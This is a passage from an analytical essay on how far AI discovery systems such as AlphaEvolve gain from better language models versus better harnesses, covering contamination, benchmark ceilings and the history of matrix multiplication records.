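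Other experiments come close to the missing combinations. Ellenberg and colleagues put Gemini 2.0 Flash into a new version of FunSearch, but their runs cost 50 cents each, so they are little evidence of what the model could do with FunSearch's full budget. The nearest substitute for running an older model in AlphaEvolve is the ablation with one small model, which isn't the same as using a model from 2023. Running Codey in AlphaEvolve might also require shorter prompts than usual, which would change the harness.

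Experiments that ran two newer models in each of two harnesses show that the harness can determine whether switching models improves results. *h1* compares Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 competition problems. Gemini did worse than Opus in an earlier proof loop called AxProverBase. In the h1 loop, at the same budget, Gemini did better because it used the tools and stored text more efficiently.

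The results on the number-sequence conjectures come from different models in different systems, so the effect of a better system can easily be mistaken for a few months of model progress. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines an elaborate search with Gemini 3.1 Pro, resolved 9% of the 492 conjectures. In Adamczewski's simple agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%, GPT-5.5 26% and Claude Opus 4.8 30%, at a similar cost per solved conjecture. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

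Some of that gain may come from the simpler harness. *h1* ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in its own loop on the 100 solved conjectures and matched the 66 proofs of a more elaborate Google DeepMind agent with a quarter of the budget. That agent probably used Gemini 3.1 Pro too, though Google hasn't named its model. If a simple loop also suits the number-sequence conjectures better, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score above 9% in Adamczewski's agent. Running it there would be a cheap way to test this.

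### When scores can't rise further

A better model cannot improve on a solution that is already optimal. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of its first problems. If all of those constructions are optimal, even a perfect model could improve on at most about a quarter of the set.

For some problems, mathematicians have already proved what the best possible result is, so a new model can only match it. The kissing number, for example, is known exactly in dimensions 1 to 4 and in dimension 8. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the best proven upper limit is 868. There may be room for improvement, but the true maximum could also be close to 593.

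An unchanged record isn't necessarily a limit either. AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 on the minimum overlap problem stayed the same from one paper to the next, but TTT-Discover later improved it to 0.380876.

Benchmark scores can also reach a maximum. PutnamBench is a collection of 672 past university competition problems, of which *h1* counts 670 as solvable. The h1 loop solved all 670 with GPT-5.5, and *Eureka* (2026) reports the same score for a different harness with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The tie doesn't mean that the two models are equally good at proving theorems.

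In such cases, the number of proposals or the amount of money needed to reach a given score is a better measure than the final score itself. One model may need far less of either than another. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol differed more clearly in the budget they needed to prove 66 conjectures than in their highest scores.

The easiest open problems tend to be solved first, so the success rate on those that remain can fall from one generation of models to the next even as the models improve.

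The size of an advance over a previous record is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how much effort people had already put into the problem. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how AlphaEvolve found certain extreme graphs (networks of connected points) with as many as 163 points, while earlier computer searches had reached only 10. The result is useful in complexity theory, but the comparison doesn't show how much a better model contributed.

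### Solutions in the training data

Newer models are usually trained on more recent text, which may include the solution to a test problem. A system's results could then improve with a newer model because the model reproduces that solution, not because the system has become better at finding new ones.

Epoch AI's October 2026 test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, shows why it is hard to compare generations of models. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen that method. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the method. That information, rather than greater skill at invention, could account for some or all of the improvement.

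Mathematical constructions pose the same problem. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets in a four-dimensional space. These sets contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve's construction matched one from a published paper everywhere outside a three-dimensional part of the space, although they had not given the system that paper. The paper may have been in the underlying model's training data, or the search may have found the same structure independently.

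Their own paper makes later comparisons harder, because it came with a public collection of AlphaEvolve's constructions and some of the programs that found them. Any model trained on that material could start a new search with the old answer. But the collection also includes a starting program and prompt for the first autocorrelation inequality, which researchers can use to test models whose training ended before the release.

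*Formal Conjectures* (2026) hid existing proofs of the test problems from the systems it tested. This stops an agent from copying a proof it finds during the test, but not from using one that its model learned in training. Adamczewski suggests a stricter rule for future comparisons, which is to exclude every conjecture resolved before a model's training data ended and compare all models on the rest. The training data for the models in that study ended before AlphaProof Nexus's proofs were published, so the models can't have learned those proofs.

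### The pace compared with general capability

Epoch AI's capability index is a reasonable measure of the general trend. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so models from different years remain comparable even after individual tests become too easy.

At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, leading models would have gained about seven points on the index in the six months between the two AlphaEvolve papers. The reported results improved over that period on problems where people had added a hint or more running time. Google did not publish a comparison in which only the model changed, so these improvements don't show whether better models led to better results.

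The proof experiments allow a more useful comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol came out at most about six months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, a period in which the index would also rise by up to seven points. Between the two models, the budget needed to prove 66 conjectures in the h1 loop fell almost threefold. Adamczewski found that solving ten percentage points more of the number-sequence conjectures costs about ten times as much. At that rate, the saving is equivalent to solving four to five percentage points more, similar to the small lead Adamczewski found for the newest models.

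In a simple proof loop, a new generation of models so far seems to improve results about as much as tripling the budget. This rough estimate comes from two sets of problems and may not apply to program searches such as AlphaEvolve. It also leaves out problems that older models could not solve at any affordable budget. Tripling the budget might not help with a problem like the Cohen–Lenstra case, but a better model or harness could make it solvable.

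### AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini

Discovery systems can also speed up the training of the language models they use. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel, a low-level program for specialised chips, that handles matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for dividing large matrices into blocks. Novikov and colleagues report that the new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

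A 23% increase in the kernel's speed shortens training by much less than 23% because the kernel is only one part of training. The increase cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, so if it saves 1% of total training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of that total. Ten further savings of 1% would shorten training by just under 10%.

A 1% saving is valuable to a company that spends heavily on training, but it can explain very little of the general trend. If the computing power used for leading models tripled each year, that growth would add 1% in about three days. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since AlphaEvolve took days to do work that normally took several months. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and estimated that such improvements take months to benefit the next version of AlphaEvolve.

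They also reported a 32% speed increase for another kernel, FlashAttention, when running a finished model rather than training one. Google Cloud later repeated the 23% and 1% figures for Gemini's training.

A year after the first announcement, Novikov and colleagues described wider use of AlphaEvolve inside Google but gave no new figure for training time. Google was regularly using it to design AI chips, and one of its circuit designs went into the next generation of those chips. In two days, it found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data. That work had previously taken people months. It also reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%.

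Novikov and colleagues proposed improving Gemini more directly by training the next models on what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current ones. This could make future versions of AlphaEvolve better, but a model trained this way would have an unfair advantage in later tests on the same problems.

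## How specialised systems without language models have fared

Specialised systems handle one kind of problem and use no general language model. Matrix multiplication is a good case for comparing them with hybrid systems, because both have worked on the same targets. If language models had given hybrids a lasting lead, specialised systems should have stopped winning back records after AlphaEvolve's results in May 2025.

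### Counting multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the result C. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven:

```
m1 = (a11 + a22) * (b11 + b22)
m2 = (a21 + a22) * b11
m3 = a11 * (b12 - b22)
m4 = a22 * (b21 - b11)
m5 = (a11 + a12) * b22
m6 = (a21 - a11) * (b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22) * (b21 + b22)

c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
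c12 = m3 + m5
c21 = m2 + m4
c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
```

Strassen's method needs more additions than the ordinary one, but these matter little for large matrices. The entries a11, b11 and so on can themselves be matrices, and multiplying two large matrices takes far longer than adding them. A 4 × 4 matrix, for example, can be split into four 2 × 2 blocks. Strassen's formulas then need seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49, compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

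The rule for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices fits into a 4 × 4 × 4 array of numbers, called a tensor. Its three directions stand for the four entries of A, of B and of C. The cell T_ijk contains 1 if the product of A's entry i and B's entry j is part of C's entry k, and 0 otherwise. A method with R multiplications is a way of writing this array as a sum of R terms:

T_ijk = Σ_r u_ri v_rj w_rk, with r running from 1 to R

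Each term is one multiplication. The numbers u and v give the combinations of entries to multiply, and w gives the places in C where the product goes. For m3 above, u selects a11, v selects b12 − b22, and w adds the product to c12 and c22. The smallest possible R, called the rank of the tensor, is therefore the minimum number of multiplications. It is 7 for 2 × 2 matrices. Nobody knows the rank for 3 × 3 matrices, and the best known method, from 1976, uses 23 multiplications.

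It is easy to check a proposed sum but hard to find a short one. For 4 × 4 matrices, the array has 4,096 cells, and writing a sum of 48 terms means choosing 2,304 numbers.

Records also depend on the kind of number in the matrices. The field with two elements contains only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. A method that uses this cancellation may fail for ordinary numbers.

### AlphaTensor and flip graphs

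DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for matrix multiplication methods as a single-player game. A neural network learned by trial and error which terms to subtract from the tensor representing the multiplication to reduce it to zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found methods that use 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices and 96 for 5 × 5 matrices over the two-element field.

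A year later, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer introduced flip graph search, which needs no neural network. It starts from a correct method and makes random changes that keep it correct. Suppose the method computes two products with a common factor, a·b and a·b′. It can compute a·(b + b′) and a·b′ instead, because a·b is the difference between them. This change, called a flip, leaves the number of multiplications the same. After many flips, the method may add a·b and a·b′ to exactly the same entries of C. The single product a·(b + b′) can then replace both, which saves a multiplication. When the search gets stuck, it temporarily adds a multiplication to reach other methods.

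*Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) describes how the record for multiplying 5 × 5 matrices fell to 93 multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer got no lower than 97 when they started from the ordinary method, but easily reached 95 when they started from AlphaTensor's method, which uses 96. Arai and colleagues reached 94 in 2024 by building up from 2 × 2 matrices through the sizes in between, which also took much less computing. In 2025, Moosbauer and Michael Poole reached 93 by searching only among symmetric methods, the same kind of restriction that had helped FunSearch with admissible sets.

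### Records since AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's language model rewrote a program that uses gradient descent to look for short sums. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the record on 38, beat it on 14 and fell short on two. The best-known of the 14 new methods multiplies 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody had found a method for real or complex numbers that uses fewer than 49 and also works on blocks. The ablation gave only weak evidence that the larger model helped on this task.

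A month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, used a symmetry of the tensor to turn AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only fractions. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix.

By October 2025, Kauers and Wood had used flip graph search to improve about thirty records for matrix multiplication, including three that AlphaEvolve had set or equalled in May. They started some searches from AlphaEvolve's methods, but searches that started elsewhere also found every improvement these produced. A search that built its starting points by joining methods for smaller matrices found all three of the improvements on AlphaEvolve.

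*Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, 2026) improved the multiplication methods for 79 more matrix sizes with open-source flip graph software. Three months later, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) improved the methods for 207 of 680 sizes using a laptop and a desktop computer. Only about a tenth of those gains came from flip graph search alone, and the rest came mostly from a better way of combining methods for small matrices into methods for larger ones.

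In one example, a method with 20 multiplications and another with 14 combine into a method for the size 4 × 12 × 8 with 20 × 14 = 280 multiplications. But the first method contains four pairs of products with a common factor. Computing each pair as one larger matrix product takes 26 multiplications instead of the 28 needed for two separate products, which reduces the total to 4 × 26 + 12 × 14 = 272.

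None of these 207 sizes is among the 14 for which AlphaEvolve set records, and most involve larger matrices. The results show that specialised methods remain productive, but not that they beat AlphaEvolve on those 14 sizes.

More efficient use of hardware has also helped. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of flip graph search rewritten for graphics processors. It runs over a billion steps per second on a single processor, which for 7 × 7 matrices is about 380 times as fast as the previous search of this type. It cut the 7 × 7 record over the two-element field from 248 multiplications to 245. It also matched AlphaTensor's 2022 record of 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices in all ten test runs, taking 40 seconds on average.

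The table gives the record history for a selection of sizes. "Two-element" marks methods for the two-element field.

| Size | Multiplications | Year | Source of the record | Language model in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 23 | 1976 | Laderman | No |
| 4 × 4 | 49 | 1969 | Strassen's formulas, used twice | No |
| 4 × 4 | 47 (two-element) | 2022 | AlphaTensor | No |
| 4 × 4 | 48 (complex) | 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Yes |
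| 4 × 4 | 48 (fractions) | 2025 | Algebra applied to AlphaEvolve's method | Only in the starting method |
| 5 × 5 | 96 (two-element) | 2022 | AlphaTensor | No |
| 5 × 5 | 95 (two-element) | 2023 | Flip graph search from AlphaTensor's method | No |
| 5 × 5 | 94 (two-element) | 2024 | Flip graph search | No |
| 5 × 5 | 93 | 2025 | Flip graph search with symmetry | No |
| 7 × 7 | 248 (two-element) | 2025 | Flip graph search | No |
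| 7 × 7 | 245 (two-element) | 2026 | Flip graph search on a graphics processor | No |
| 3 × 4 × 8 | 74 | 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Yes |
| 3 × 4 × 8 | 73 | 2025 | Flip graph search | No |
| 3 × 5 × 7 | 80 | 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Yes |
| 3 × 5 × 7 | 79 | 2025 | Flip graph search | No |
| 4 × 5 × 6 | 90 | 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Yes |
| 4 × 5 × 6 | 89 (two-element) | 2025 | Flip graph search | No |
| 4 × 4 × 10 | 115 | 2026 | Flip graph search | No |

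Within five months, specialised searches had found ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve in three of its 14 results, one of them only over the two-element field. These searches did not call a language model or start from AlphaEvolve's methods, though programmers may have used AI assistants to write some of the newer search software.

The 48-multiplication method is the main exception. Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search*, used 1,007 core-days to search many types of matrix multiplication and did not find it. The method contains halves, so searches over the two-element field cannot find it, because 2 equals 0 in that field and dividing by 2 is impossible. But Khoruzhii and colleagues also searched over the three-element field, which allows halves, and found other methods there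 that need them, so the halves don't explain why they missed this one. Kauers and Wood also searched over fields with three and five elements but found no improvements.

AlphaEvolve could find such a method partly because of choices people had made. Its starting program already used complex numbers, and Novikov and colleagues had set the evaluator to round entries to whole numbers or halves. A specialised optimiser with the same set-up might have found the method too, but the language model's many changes to the program may have been essential. Telling these explanations apart would require a run without the language model that used the same amount of computing.

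A much newer language model has not improved the 3 × 3 record either. *55 Additions Suffice for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication at Rank 23* (2026) describes an attempt to find a method with 22 multiplications using agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The person in charge later redirected the agents towards reducing additions, and they cut the number to 55 in a 23-multiplication method that Perminov had already published.

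### The exponent for very large matrices

Methods for multiplying very large matrices are usually compared by an exponent, ω, where multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations. The ordinary method gives 3, Strassen's gives about 2.81, and a 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices gives about 2.79. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.371339 by 2025 using the laser method, which produced every improvement for 40 years. Its later versions require solving a large numerical optimisation problem.

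In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026), Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the upper bound on the exponent to 2.371177. They first rewrote the problem for graphics processors, which let them adjust nearly 7 million numbers at once, up from about 25,000. Gradient-based optimisation alone then lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve modified the optimisation program and brought the total improvement to 0.000162, so its share was about 40%. Some of that share may come from extra computing time, because each new program continued from the best solution its parent program had found.

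*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 6 October 2026) lowered the laser-method bound slightly further, to 2.371159. Zadeh used a numerical optimiser with about 213,000 adjustable numbers, and the abstract mentions no language model.

By then, a general model had made both results obsolete. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematics included a bound of 2.258 on the exponent in late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. On 24 November, OpenAI released what it presents as a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which would mean it cannot be lowered further. Maier adds that OpenAI reports a Lean version for methods without division, but that by 30 November nobody had reported an independent check or a specialist's assessment. OpenAI's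 model used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per selected result, according to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026).

Mathematicians have since built on the upper bound. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that comes as close to 9/4 as desired but is far too slow for any practical matrix size. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extends the bound to every number system in which division works.

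The drop from 2.371339 to 2.25 is about 750 times as large as the improvement made with AlphaEvolve's help. Dupont and colleagues had written in August that larger gains would probably need new mathematical ideas, and OpenAI's model supplied some within two months. Specialised optimisation could only refine the existing technique. The case that progress depends on better general models is therefore much stronger for the exponent than for small matrices, where a quick numerical search can still find improvements. However, nobody has reported how an older model would do on the same problem with the same computing budget, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a newer model.

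Even if 9/4 is the final answer for the exponent, there is room for progress on small sizes. OpenAI's manuscript also gives a minimum number of multiplications for each size, n^(9/4)/2 rounded up, but for 4 × 4 matrices that is only 12. Researchers are using language models to raise such minimums too, as in *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6* (2026).

### Why milestones from the same model count for less

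A forecaster might treat each new record as a rough measurement of how fast AI discovery is advancing. Averaging several measurements reduces the error, but by less when their errors share a cause. AlphaEvolve, AlphaProof Nexus and Cogentic all use Gemini models, so one unusually good version of Gemini could help all three set records within a few months. A forecaster who counted those records as separate signs of progress would be too confident in the trend.

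Suppose there are n measurements with equal variance, and every pair has the same correlation r. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent measurements:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten milestones and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of independent milestones is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. The 0.8 is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real correlation. At 0.5 the effective number would be 1.8, and at 0.2 it would be 3.6. Adding more milestones of the same kind makes little difference, since even a hundred with a correlation of 0.8 count as fewer than 1.25 independent ones.

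A record from a specialised system can therefore be very informative to a forecaster. If its error were independent of the other ten, adding it with the right weight would raise the effective number from about 1.2 to 2.2. But specialised records are related too. Kauers and Moosbauer started one search from AlphaTensor's method, and Perminov's 207 improvements share software and many building blocks, so they amount to far fewer than 207 separate signs of progress.

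The right value of r depends on how much the language model determines these systems' results. If results improve mainly with the model, systems that share one should have highly correlated results. If results depend mostly on the search method, the correlation should be lower, unless the systems also share a harness. Open-source systems often borrow AlphaEvolve's design, which could make their results correlated even when their models differ. Researchers could estimate r by forecasting each system's results and checking whether the forecasts for systems with the same model tend to be wrong in the same direction.

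### What each view predicts if models stall

The three views would be easier to tell apart if general models stopped improving for two years while researchers kept working on harnesses, evaluators and hardware.

If results rise with the underlying model and models stopped improving, hybrids would still set some records as people applied existing models to new problems, but progress would soon slow. The comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that about six months of model progress is worth a threefold increase in budget. At that rate, offsetting two years without model progress would take about 80 times the budget (3⁴). This is a rough extrapolation from one pair of models in mathematical proof.

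If the results come mostly from search and automatic scoring, a stall in language model progress would make little difference. Better selection rules, faster evaluators and cheaper computing would keep producing new records, much as faster flip graph search did for multiplying 7 × 7 matrices.

If improving solutions is a separate skill, developers might still be able to train models to revise programs better while the models' general scores stayed flat. Hybrids would then improve on the tasks covered by that training. If that training stalled too, the only gains from models would come from choosing existing ones that are better at revising programs.

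| View | Hybrid systems during the stall | Evidence against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Results rise with the model | Progress slows sharply unless budgets grow | Results keep rising at the old pace on the same budget |
| Search and scoring do most of the work | Progress continues at nearly the old pace | Progress slows sharply despite better harnesses |
| Refinement is a separate skill | Progress continues where developers train for refinement | Models with that training do no better in searches than others with the same general score |

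Under all three views, specialised systems would carry on much as before, so they could serve as a control group. If hybrids slowed down and flip graph search did not, the stalled models would be the likely cause. If both slowed down, the remaining records might be close to optimal. The comparison would be less clear if the researchers behind specialised systems relied heavily on AI to write their software, because a stall in the models could slow their work too.

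Researchers could imitate a stall in language model progress by using the same open-weight model from 2026 until 2028 while improving the harness around it. They could test it each year alongside the newest models, keeping the problems and budget the same.
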